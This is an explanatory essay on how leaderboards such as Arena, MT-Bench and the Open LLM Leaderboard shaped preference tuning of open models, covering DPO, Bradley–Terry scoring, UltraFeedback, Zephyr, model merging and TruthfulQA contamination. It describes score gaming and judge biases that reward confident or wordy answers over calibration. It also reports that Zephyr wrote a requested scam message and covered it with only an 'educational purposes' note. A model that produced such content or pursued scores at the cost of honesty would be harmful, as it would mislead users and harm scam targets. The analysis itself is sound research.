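# How leaderboard competition changed what preference tuning of open models optimizes for

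## What preference tuning trains, and what leaderboards score

A leaderboard for language models is a public table that ranks them by a score, usually for performance on given tasks. Hugging Face, which hosts many downloadable models, uses the word "arena" in its *Leaderboards documentation* for leaderboards where people compare two models and vote. Since 2023, leaderboards have mattered a good deal to developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and tune further. A high rank brings users and press coverage. When the Chinese company Moonshot launched its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported its rank on Arena, the public leaderboard based on blind user votes, and which American models it had passed there.

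Developers have tuned open models with leaderboard rankings in mind. To judge how this changed the models, a reader needs to know how training turns a text predictor into an assistant and how a leaderboard turns a model's answers into a score. Both rely largely on somebody choosing the better of two answers.

### From text prediction to preferences

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of writing, much of it from the web. At this stage, the model may well continue a question with more questions, since web pages often do. Post-training is all the training after that. It usually starts with instruction tuning, in which people write requests with good answers and the model learns to reproduce the answers.

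Instruction tuning is limited in practice because somebody has to write every answer, and a good example doesn't show how much worse another fluent answer would have been. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues noted in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that judging two existing answers is often easier than writing one. Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers so that it favours the kind that somebody marked as better.

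OpenAI's InstructGPT is the best-known early case. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and started from GPT-3, a plain text predictor. The contractors wrote answers for a set of about 13,000 requests, which served for instruction tuning. For a set of 33,000 requests they ranked between four and nine machine-written answers each; a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. From these pairs the team trained a reward model, which reads a request and an answer and returns a single number predicting how well people would like the answer. For a request x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, training minimises

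$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where r is the reward model's number and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. That value is the predicted chance that a labeller picks the first answer. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

The last step was reinforcement learning. The model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the model towards answers with higher scores. Training also penalised the model more the further it drifted from its instruction-tuned starting point, because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on. Labellers preferred answers from a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

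The reward model's score reflects the preferences of particular labellers following particular instructions. The labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so on more than a quarter of comparisons there was no shared preference to learn. When a user asked for something harmful, Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, but in the final evaluation they asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The preferences used to train the model therefore already differed from the standard used to judge it in 2022, before leaderboards were involved.

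### Direct preference optimization

Reinforcement learning of this kind takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. The team has to train a separate reward model and then generate new answers throughout the tuning run. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in May 2023, requires neither step. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and more stable training as DPO's main advantages.

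The method starts from the same goal as PPO: make the expected reward high, minus β times the drift from a reference model. Mathematicians had long known the exact solution to that problem. The best model π gives each answer the probability

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round and solved it for the reward, which gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x). The reward model's loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same request, and Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss. With Δ_w and Δ_l for the values of log(π_θ/π_ref) on the preferred and the rejected answer, and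 𝔼 for the average over a dataset D of answer pairs, it reads:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_w-\beta\,\Delta_l\big)\big]$$

Here π_θ is the model being trained, and π_ref is a frozen reference copy, normally the instruction-tuned model from which training starts. Each Δ is the change in an answer's log-probability from π_ref to π_θ, and β times Δ serves as the reward. The loss falls as the preferred answer's Δ increases relative to the rejected answer's.

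Take one pair. A user asks why the sky is blue; the preferred answer is a full paragraph and the rejected answer one short sentence. Let β be 0.1, and suppose the models assign these log probabilities to the two texts:

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −42 | −34 |
| Model in training | −40 | −35 |
| Change | +2 | −1 |
| Implicit reward (change × 0.1) | +0.2 | −0.1 |

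The difference in implicit reward is 0.3, and σ(0.3) is 0.574, so the loss for the pair is −log 0.574, or 0.554. At the start of training both changes were zero, σ(0) was 0.5 and the loss was 0.693, so the model has made a little progress. If training continues until the changes reach +20 and −10, the difference is 3, σ(3) is 0.953 and the loss drops to 0.049. The pair then has almost no further effect on the model, because DPO weights each pair by how wrongly the implicit reward orders it.

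The short answer is still the more probable one in the table (−35 against −40) because it has fewer words, but the loss depends only on the change from the reference. A larger β holds the model closer to its starting point. With β at 0.5, the same small changes of +2 and −1 already give a loss of 0.201, which leaves little pressure to move further.

The formula doesn't include the reason one answer was preferred. The loss would be the same if the paragraph about the sky were false and the short sentence true. The two texts differ in length, tone, layout, correctness and perhaps in whether they answer at all, and the model can learn from any of these differences. The labellers' choices therefore determine what DPO optimizes for, whether the labellers are contractors, website visitors or another language model.

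### Three ways to produce a score

*Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*, published by the research organisation LMSYS in June 2023, listed all three kinds of score for each model: its result on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam; its grade from GPT-4 on a set of conversations called MT-Bench; and a rating computed from 42,000 user votes.

For a multiple-choice test, an evaluation program commonly gives the model a question with its options and reads the probability the model assigns to each option. The option with the highest probability counts as the answer, and the score is the share of questions answered correctly. If the correct option gets a probability of 0.31 and the other three get 0.29, 0.22 and 0.18, the model earns the full point, just as it would with 0.97. The model writes no text, so its style of answering doesn't affect the score. Such tests are cheap to run and anyone can reproduce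 them, but *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) points out that the questions are not open-ended and that, because they stay fixed, they can end up in training data (contamination).

Open-ended answers need a judge, such as an LLM judge, a language model that scores answers or chooses the better of two. In a paired comparison, it reads a question with one answer from the candidate and one from a fixed baseline model. The candidate's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, so 300 wins out of 500 is 60%. The figure means little unless the baseline is named, since 60% against a weak model may be worse than 40% against a strong one. MT-Bench uses grades instead of paired comparisons. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes LLM judges as a scalable approximation of human preferences that would otherwise be very expensive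 to obtain. The scores also reflect the judge's own biases, including a bias toward long answers that one leaderboard later added a correction for.

Arena ranks models by visitors' votes. A visitor types any request, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". The names appear only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast with the names visible do not count towards the ranking. By January 2024 Chiang and colleagues had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. By 22 November 2026 Arena (2026) showed 9.24 million votes on 427 models for its text ranking alone.

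A plain share of wins would be unfair here, because some models meet stronger opponents than others. Arena instead fits the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor one number and predicts every match from the difference between two numbers. On Arena's scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where R is the Arena score. The base of 10 and the divisor of 400 come from chess, whose Elo ratings Arena adopted at its launch in 2023; the ranking library Scorio uses the same expression. Elo adjusts ratings after each game and gives recent games more weight, which suits chess players, who improve and decline. A downloaded model stays as it is. In December 2023 LMSYS therefore announced, in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), that it would fit all votes at once and look for the ratings under which the recorded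 votes are most probable, regardless of their order. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. The scores still look like chess ratings because of a rescaling that Arena itself describes as purely cosmetic.

In Arena's ranking for 16 to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon stood first with 1527 points and Kimi K3 stood 22nd with 1488, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Applying the rating formula to the 39-point gap gives 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 0.556. Gemini 4 Carbon should therefore take about 56% of blind comparisons with Kimi K3, counting each tie as half a win. For example, 46 wins, 20 ties and 34 losses in every hundred votes would produce that figure. The gap was the same the week before, when the two models scored 1526 and 1487.

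The scores are estimates, with a margin of error of ±10 points for the leader and ±4 for Kimi K3. Within those margins, the gap between them could be 25 to 53 points and the leader's expected win rate 54% to 58%, so their order is fairly secure. The order of the leader and second-place Gemini 4 Argon is not secure, because only 7 points separate them. For such cases Arena publishes a rank spread, which gives the best and worst place that a model's margin allows.

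A preference that a user comparing the two models would barely notice therefore separated them by twenty-one places. Any habit that wins six more votes in every hundred adds about 40 points, whether it is better reasoning or a friendlier opening line. This is one reason Arena later added style control, a statistical correction that estimates how models would rank if their answers had the same length and formatting. Arena reported that the correction noticeably changed the rankings.

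The reward model and the DPO loss also use the Bradley–Terry formula, apart from the scale. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) distinguishes arenas, which treat each language model as a player and estimate its strength, from reward modelling, which treats each answer to a request as a player and aims to predict how new answers would fare. Preference tuning makes a model's answers more likely to win paired comparisons, and win rates and Arena scores measure how often they win. If the people or judges who label the training pairs share the tastes of those who decide the ranking, tuning should raise the score almost by definition.

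Multiple-choice accuracy has no such tie to preference tuning, and the two can diverge. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 tuned on two large collections of public test tasks. Against a common baseline, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 73% of the time and those of the other two models 27% and 30% of the time. The researchers attributed this partly to the kind of work users wanted. Question answering and classification made up about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, found that the two kinds of score still differed in early November 2026, with OpenAI's models doing better on standardised tests than in human votes.

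### What one preference score can miss

A preference score combines judgments of many qualities. Four of these qualities recur throughout the history of open models, and each can get worse while the score stays the same or rises.

If a visitor asks for a message that would trick pensioners into giving up their bank details, a model that refuses will probably lose the vote to one that writes it well, because the visitor wanted the message. Such requests are rare. An automatic filter flagged 3% of the requests in Chiang and colleagues' data as unsafe. If a model refused all of them and lost every one of those votes, where it would otherwise have won half, its win rate against equal opponents would fall from 50% to 48.5%. It would lose about ten points, assuming the ranking counts those votes. That difference is small as a measure of safety, but it separated fourth place from tenth in the November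 2026 ranking.

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request. For example, a parent asks which cleaning products are dangerous to store together, and the model declines to discuss toxic chemicals. Voters also mark this down, and they are right to. But the total is the same whether a model lost three votes in a hundred by declining to help with fraud or by declining to answer parents' safety questions. A developer who looks only at the score therefore has the same incentive to remove both kinds of refusal.

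Honesty means not stating what the model represents as false, which is different from getting facts right. A user might ask for a paragraph about "Ozymandias" and say that Byron wrote it, when in fact Shelley did. A model that goes along with this is dishonest if it represents Shelley as the author, but mistaken if it learned the wrong name. The paragraph may be the same in either case, and a user who believes Byron wrote the poem may prefer it to a correction. Ouyang and colleagues conceded that they could not measure honesty, since that would require comparing a model's output with its "belief" about the correct answer. They measured truthfulness instead, partly with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

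Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Consider two models that each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. One sounds certain every time. The other sounds certain on 50 questions, of which it gets 48 right, and expresses doubt on the other 50, of which it gets 22 right. A doctor or a lawyer would much rather have the second model, because its doubt shows which answers need checking. But the two models have the same accuracy, and a voter who sees one answer from each cannot tell which is better calibrated, because calibration shows only across many answers. The voter may simply find the confident tone more pleasant to read. Voters also have little reason to prefer abstention, which means answering "I don't know" instead of guessing, because a guess at least looks like an answer.

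Preference tuning need not damage these qualities. On closed tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. When Ouyang and colleagues told the models to reply "I have no comment" if uncertain, the tuned models leaned towards that reply over a confident falsehood more than GPT-3 did. InstructGPT's labellers had passed a screening test and worked from detailed written instructions. Visitors to a voting site have no such screening or instructions, so a developer who trains on their preferences gets data without either safeguard.

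### How a leaderboard reaches the model

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A score may track helpfulness well until developers start training models to raise it. They will then also find ways to raise it that don't make the models more helpful, so the score can keep rising after helpfulness has levelled off.

A leaderboard can exert this pressure through the training data. A developer may collect requests like those on the leaderboard, or label answer pairs with the judge that the leaderboard uses. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the requests and answers alone in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They raised the share of Arena data in an instruction-tuning mixture from zero to 70%. The win rate on ArenaHard, a test set that resembles Arena's requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Several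 of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena, but the experiment was clean because they changed the data while keeping the training budget fixed. It is harder to establish whether a given developer chose such data to improve its ranking, since a small team might use the same data simply because it is free.

Test results also influence which tuning method a team uses, because teams compare methods and settings on some set of tests and keep what does well there. In an early example, InstructGPT, PPO lowered the model's results on several public tests, including HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Ouyang and colleagues responded by mixing some of the original text-prediction training back into the procedure, which recovered most of the loss without lowering labellers' preference for the model. They made this sensible repair because they had run those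 tests. If PPO had damaged calibration instead, they would have had no reason to change anything based on those results. Similarly, a team that chooses between DPO and its rivals by win rate alone won't see whether a method has damaged refusals or honesty.

Leaderboards can also influence which finished model the public receives. Developers usually end a project with several candidate versions, and Arena lets companies test unreleased ones under codenames. Its FAQ presents this as a way for users to influence which models move forward. Only versions that the company decides to release get a score on the public table. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release in 2025. Picking the version with the highest score favours luck as well as quality, because every score has a margin of error and the highest is the most likely to be an overestimate. It also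 favours whichever version voters liked best, whatever their reasons. Readers of the published training recipe can't see this selection, because all the candidates may come from the same data and method.

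## 2023: the first open rankings and cheap preference tuning

Four public rankings of chat models opened within about two months in the spring of 2023: Chatbot Arena, AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Anyone could read them for free, and developers of open models soon advertised their models' ranks. By the end of the year, preference tuning had also become cheap enough that a small team could check its model's rank, tune for a few hours on two rented servers and check again.

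### Votes and grades from GPT-4

Arena started in late April with several open models. After a week and 4,700 votes, Chiang and colleagues published a first table of nine models, with Vicuna-13B on top at 1169 points. LMSYS had built Vicuna itself by tuning Meta's LLaMA on conversations that chatbot users had shared. LLaMA-13B, the untuned base model, scored 932. By the rating formula, Vicuna should win about 80% of votes between the two. Tuning made much less difference on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, where LMSYS listed Vicuna-13B at 52.1% and LLaMA-13B at 47.0% that June.

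Votes take time to collect, though, and developers want to know quickly whether a training run helped. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, which uses GPT-4 as the judge instead of human voters. It has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, science and the humanities. Each question has a follow-up. For example, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrites it with every sentence starting with the letter A. GPT-4 grades both answers from 1 to 10, and the model's score is the average of the 160 grades. Many open models did worse on the follow-ups. Vicuna-7B averaged 6.69 on first answers and 5.30 on second ones, while GPT-4 stayed at about 9.

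To check the judge, Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with them on 85% of comparisons, and they agreed with one another on 81%. But on maths questions GPT-4 marked a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials, or 3 of 20 when it first worked out a reference answer. When the researchers padded answers by repeating a list in other words, GPT-4 rated the padded version higher in 8.7% of cases, and two weaker judges did so in 91.3%.

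Zheng and colleagues tuned LLaMA-7B on only about 3,000 selected conversations. Its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, while its MMLU score rose from 35.2% to 37.3%. They concluded that a small set of good conversations quickly teaches a model a style that GPT-4 rates highly. They also wrote that their study "emphasizes helpfulness but largely neglects safety". They expected that a judge with different instructions could grade honesty and harmlessness in the same way, but the ranking that developers used had no such grades.

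AlpacaEval is a test from Tatsu Lab, a research group at Stanford. Its code repository dates from 25 May 2023, according to RepositoryStats' *tatsu-lab / alpaca_eval*. GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the score is the model's win rate. The instructions in Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval* warned that the test doesn't measure a model's risks and shouldn't be used to decide whether to release the model. Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* also cautioned that judges such as GPT-4 may favour long answers and models tuned on the judges' own output.

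### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face's ranking began when one of its research teams tried to compare several published models. The team found this nearly impossible, because developers reported scores without the code behind them or with prompts chosen to show a model at its best. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* describes how the team then ran every model itself on the same questions in the same order. The team used an open testing program from the non-profit lab EleutherAI and ran it whenever the company's computers had spare time.

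Anyone could submit a downloadable model, at no cost. Hugging Face tested submissions in the order they arrived, and some users sent in many variants at once. The list of tests changed during the year:

| Test | Task | Period on the list in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science questions | From the start |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the likeliest continuation of a scene | From the start |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | From the start |
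| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | From the start |
| Winogrande | Choosing which of two words fits a gap | From autumn |
| GSM8K | School maths problems with written answers | From autumn |
| DROP | Counting, sorting and sums on a given text | A few weeks in autumn |

Models were ranked by the plain average of their raw percentages, so a point counted the same on every test. But guessing earns about 25% on MMLU, which offers four options, 50% on Winogrande and nothing on GSM8K. In an example that Hugging Face gave later, model A gets 52% on a two-option test and 0% on a test with written answers, while model B gets 40% and 10%. A leads by 26 to 25, although its 52% is close to what guessing would earn. If chance performance counts as zero, B leads clearly. Until Hugging Face changed the rule in 2024, a developer who wanted to climb the ranking could look for the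 test on which points were easiest to gain.

The early scores were also unreliable because they depended on which program ran the test. Falcon-40B, a model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, reached first place amid much publicity from a Hugging Face founder, as Analytics India Magazine reported. Other researchers then noticed that LLaMA's MMLU score was far below the one Meta had published. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared several programs that run MMLU. Hugging Face's own program gave LLaMA-65B 48.8% and Falcon-40B 52.7%, while the original MMLU program gave them 63.6% and 55.8%, reversing their order. The original looks only at the probabilities of the letters A to D, whereas Hugging Face's version compared the probabilities of the complete answers. The company adopted a corrected program and retested all the models.

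In the autumn, *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (clefourrier, 2023) announced three more tests and new runs for more than 2,000 models. One of the tests, DROP, failed almost immediately, with most models scoring below 10 out of 100. The program cut every answer at the first full stop, so "12.25" became "12". Good models also tended to follow the pattern of the examples and write another question after their answer, and the extra words lowered their scores. Hugging Face removed the test after about three weeks and published an explanation of the fault, *Open LLM Leaderboard*.

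These episodes were embarrassing, but outsiders could trace a suspicious score to a line of code because the testing program and the models' individual answers were public. One Hugging Face forum user traced a fault in how the program split text and calculated that it had lowered LLaMA models' scores by about five points on average. Outsiders could not check a private company's self-reported score this way. Open developers also gained free test runs, which were valuable to teams without their own cluster.

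The ranking drew more than two million visitors in ten months, so a high place brought a model attention. In Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard*, an early contributor to the project argued that its main use was discovery, since there was hardly any other way to find a model with almost no downloads from an unknown organisation. He was answering SemiAnalysis, a research firm that had accused Hugging Face of tricking the open-source movement into building models "that are useless for real usage". He admitted that companies embarrassed themselves by declaring a model the best after it moved slightly ahead in the ranking, and he pointed to users who plotted scores against model size to catch cheats.

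The autumn update offers some evidence on this dispute. Adding the three tests hardly changed the order of models that had only been pretrained, but many fine-tuned models with 13 billion parameters or more changed places. The leaderboard was therefore fairly reliable for choosing a base model but less so for comparing tuned versions. Tuning for the four original tests would produce this pattern, but so would training on narrow data without regard to the ranking.

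### How UltraFeedback scored answers

Preference tuning was still expensive in the summer of 2023 because human labels were expensive. Meta tuned Llama 2-Chat, the open chat model it released that July, on human judgments. LMSYS (2023) cited an estimate that this data had cost about $8 million, and Meta did not release it. In October, a group led from Tsinghua University in Beijing published *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a free substitute labelled by GPT-4.

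They began with 63,967 requests from six public collections, including every question in TruthfulQA, which was also one of the leaderboard's tests. For each request they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to weak open models so that the answers would differ in quality. To vary the answers further, they gave each model a hidden instruction, such as a reminder to be honest. This produced 255,864 answers.

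GPT-4 then read the four answers to each request side by side and scored each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It was given a written description of every score and gave a reason for each decision. Truthfulness meant agreement with the facts and with the request. Cui and colleagues used "honesty" to mean expressing uncertainty where the model lacks knowledge, which is closer to what this field usually calls calibration. Judging that requires checking whether an answer is correct, and the researchers relied on TruthfulQA and one other dataset for reference answers.

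Few open datasets of the time recorded so much about an answer. Most of it disappeared before training. Suppose a user asks when a village church got its bell. Answer A gives a year and a lively history of the tower. Answer B names the likely century and says that the records are unclear. GPT-4 might mark them like this:

| | Instruction following | Helpfulness | Truthfulness | Honesty | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
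| Answer A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4.00 |
| Answer B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.75 |

The usual procedure averages the four marks and keeps the answer with the highest mean as the preferred one, which here is answer A. DPO receives only the two texts and their order. Training on this pair moves the model away from the answer that expressed doubt, although GPT-4 had marked that answer higher for honesty. The training file also omits the margin, so a pair with means of 4.00 and 3.75 has the same form as one with means of 4.75 and 1.50.

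Cui and colleagues had split the marks mainly to make them more reliable. They trained reward models on UltraFeedback and older human data, then tested how often the models predicted human choices. The model trained on the average of the four marks was right 71.0% of the time, compared with 69.9% for the one trained on a single overall grade. A developer could have used the published marks to give honesty more weight, but would have had to give up some of the other qualities.

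### Zephyr-7B

Zephyr, the model that made this data famous, appeared in the same month. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) built it at Hugging Face in a team called H4, short for "Helpful, Honest, Harmless, Huggy". Eight of the fourteen researchers had also built the Open LLM Leaderboard. The group wanted to turn a small text predictor into a good assistant without paying for any human labels, and started from Mistral 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral.

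Tunstall and colleagues began with instruction tuning on UltraChat, a collection of 1.47 million conversations that GPT-3.5 had written on 30 topics. Their first model, trained on the whole set, made capitalization errors and began answers with "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. They then corrected the capitals, filtered out the unhelpful replies and kept about 200,000 conversations. Other developers at the time used similar filters to remove refusals.

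They used UltraFeedback for preference tuning. Of the four answers to each prompt, they took the one with the highest mean score as the preferred answer and picked the rejected answer at random from the other three, because always picking the worst would have made the pairs too easy to tell apart. They then trained on these pairs with DPO for three epochs, with β set to 0.1.

A training run typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 processors, or 32 to 64 processor-hours. If renting one processor costs $2 an hour, a run would cost $64 to $128. This excludes the cost of GPT-4's labelling, but Cui and colleagues had already paid for that, and anyone could download the labels.

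After one pass over the data, the model ranked nearly every training pair correctly, which is normally a sign to stop training. The team continued because scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval did not fall. It released the version trained for three passes because that version did best on the benchmark, scoring 7.34 on MT-Bench against 7.00 after a single pass.

The next table compares Zephyr with larger models. The leaderboard column shows the average of the four test results that Tunstall and colleagues reported. The Arena scores come from Chiang and colleagues, who published them on 7 December 2023.

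| Model | Parameters | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate | Leaderboard average | Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 7B | 7.34 | 90.6% | 66.4 | 1045 |
| Vicuna | 33B | 7.12 | 89.0% | 65.1 | 1093 |
| Llama 2-Chat | 70B | 6.86 | 92.7% | 67.4 | 1069 |
| WizardLM | 70B | 7.71 | – | 67.3 | 1096 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | undisclosed | 7.94 | 89.4% | – | 1112 |

Zephyr, a model one tenth the size of Llama 2-Chat, beat it on MT-Bench, came close on AlpacaEval and finished one point behind on the leaderboard average. Llama 2-Chat led by an average of 5.5 points on three of the leaderboard's four tests. Zephyr made up most of that gap on the fourth, TruthfulQA, whose questions were in its preference data. It scored 57.4% there, compared with 44.9% for Llama 2-Chat.

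Human voters rated Zephyr less favourably than GPT-4 did. Zephyr has the lowest Arena score in the table, which implies that it would win about 47% of votes against Llama 2-Chat and 40% against GPT-3.5. With GPT-4 as the judge, it had beaten Llama 2-Chat on MT-Bench and GPT-3.5 on AlpacaEval. One likely reason, which Tunstall and colleagues noted themselves, is that GPT-4 tends to favour models trained on its own output and answers that are wordy but possibly wrong. GPT-4 had helped produce Zephyr's training data as well as judging its answers. The mix of questions may also matter, since Zephyr was weak at maths and coding.

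How much preference tuning contributed is also less clear than the headline figures suggest. In a comparison of single training passes, adding DPO to the instruction-tuned model raised MT-Bench from 6.64 to 7.00. AlpacaEval rose from 85.7% to 86.1%, well within the margin of error of about 1.2 points. The researchers called this a large increase on both tests, but only MT-Bench showed a real gain. The rest of the improvement seems to have come from the longer training afterwards.

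Tunstall and colleagues wrote that they were concerned with helpfulness and had not considered whether the model produces harmful output or gives illegal advice. They explained that they could train only on what publicly available models had written, and that examples of safe behaviour are harder to put together from such material. In an appendix example, the team asked for a scam text message, and the instruction-tuned model wrote one that asked for bank details. The version after DPO did too, but added a note that the message was for educational purposes. The team thought that adding hostile requests to the preference data would probably help.

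The Zephyr researchers said they left safety to future work because of the data, which counts against the view that leaderboards caused the neglect. But making Zephyr safer would have taken extra work without improving its results on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval or the Open LLM Leaderboard, the benchmarks they chose to report.

### Neural-chat, Notus, Tülu 2 and Starling

The Zephyr team published its code, data and instructions, and other groups released similar models within weeks. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, cleaned up the UltraFeedback dataset, selected new preference pairs from it and trained a model called Notus on them. Notus started from Zephyr's instruction-tuned version, so only the preference data differed.

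Intel tuned neural-chat, also built on Mistral 7B, without a judge to compare answers. In each training pair, the preferred answer came from one of OpenAI's models and the rejected answer from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. This method assumes that the stronger model's answer is always better, and it also builds the models' other differences into the preferences, including how readily each declines a request.

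Tunstall and colleagues had wondered whether their method would work on much larger models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, answered with Tülu 2, which applied DPO and UltraFeedback to Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. In December 2023 Chiang and colleagues reported it as the best open model on Arena, at 1105 points, just behind GPT-3.5 at 1112. Meta's own chat version of the same model scored 1069. That gap means Tülu 2 should win about 55% of votes between the two, even though it used free labels from GPT-4 and Meta used human labels worth millions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Meta, whose model lost votes because it was trained to refuse harmful requests, but that would probably not have deterred a team focused on its Arena score.

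Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built Starling-7B by having GPT-4 rank seven answers to each request and training a reward model on the rankings. They then went back to reinforcement learning instead of using DPO. Starling reached 1083 points on Arena, above the Llama 2-Chat model ten times its size. But the model it started from, OpenChat 3.5, already had 1077, so most of what voters liked was there before this preference tuning. A six-point lead means winning 51% of the votes, which could easily be chance because Starling had only 2,250 votes.

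All four projects used stronger models' answers or judgments in place of human preferences. This was the cheapest source of labels in 2023, whether or not a team cared about rankings, and two of the rankings also used a strong model as the judge.

### Climbing by merging

Some developers raised their leaderboard rankings without any training, by merging existing models. A model's weights are a long list of numbers, and two models tuned from the same original have lists of the same length in the same order. Merging combines these lists into a new model. If a weight is 0.20 in the original, 0.26 in one tuned version and 0.22 in another, the simplest merge averages the two tuned values to get 0.24. Task arithmetic, a common alternative, adds the changes from each version to the original weight. It might add 80% of the two changes, 0.06 and 0.02, to get 0.264.

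The merged model works surprisingly often, because light tuning leaves both versions close to the original and many of their changes don't interfere with each other. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) describes a way to reduce interference further by deleting a random share of each version's changes before merging and enlarging the rest to compensate. The researchers used this method to build two models with seven billion parameters and reported their results on the Open LLM Leaderboard. For one of them, they deleted 30% of the changes and merged NeuralBeagle14-7B with Turdus, two community models descended from a third, Beagle14-7B.

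A free program called MergeKit made this easy. The user writes a short recipe naming the source models and the method, and the program matches up the weights and produces a finished model. It can also stack layers from different models, producing what *LLMTailor* (2026) calls a "Frankenstein model". MergeKit runs on an ordinary processor with little memory, and people had used it for thousands of merges by the time *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024) appeared.

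Merging has legitimate uses, such as combining a model that is good at maths with one that is good at conversation, and it takes very little compute. With a free public leaderboard, it also gave builders a very efficient way to raise their scores. A builder could take two models from the top of the table, merge them in different proportions, submit the results and start the next round from whichever scored best. The builder didn't need new data or labels, or even to read the models' answers, because the leaderboard's test scores determined which merges to keep.

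Part of the gain in such a search is luck. Suppose somebody submits 20 equally good merges, and chance moves each average score up or down by about half a point. The best of the 20 will score roughly 0.9 points too high. Near the top of a crowded table, that can move it up several places, and the next builder will choose that model for a new merge because of its lucky score.

By mid-2024 Hugging Face had evaluated about 7,400 models. It found that several of the leading models had gone through more than 20 successive rounds of tuning and merging, and that many of the models it had tested had few users. A merged model inherits from every model that went into it. If training had made one of those models sound certain, or had included the test questions, the merged model could inherit the effect, and after 20 rounds the source was hard to trace.

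## Winter 2023 to 2025: contamination and the loss of the one honesty test

TruthfulQA was the only test of truthfulness on the first Open LLM Leaderboard. In late 2023, users noticed that two popular preference datasets contained TruthfulQA's questions. Models tuned on those datasets, or merged from such models, held many of the top places. Hugging Face flagged the ones it could trace. In June 2024 it dropped TruthfulQA, and the new version of the leaderboard had no test of truthfulness.

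### How TruthfulQA scored a model

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote *TruthfulQA* to measure how often language models repeat popular errors. It has 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a false belief, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They tested their first drafts on GPT-3 and removed those it reliably answered correctly, which left 437, then added 380 untested questions. The best model they evaluated answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The largest model in a family was usually the least truthful. For example, the largest GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, while a mid-sized version said that the mirror will shatter.

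In the main version of the test, the model writes an answer and a person judges it. Lin and colleagues counted "No comment" as truthful, since it asserts nothing false. The leaderboard had thousands of models to run and used their cheaper multiple-choice version, known as MC2. Each question comes with a list of true and false answers, and a program reads off the probability p that the model gives to each one as a reply. The score is the true answers' share of the total:

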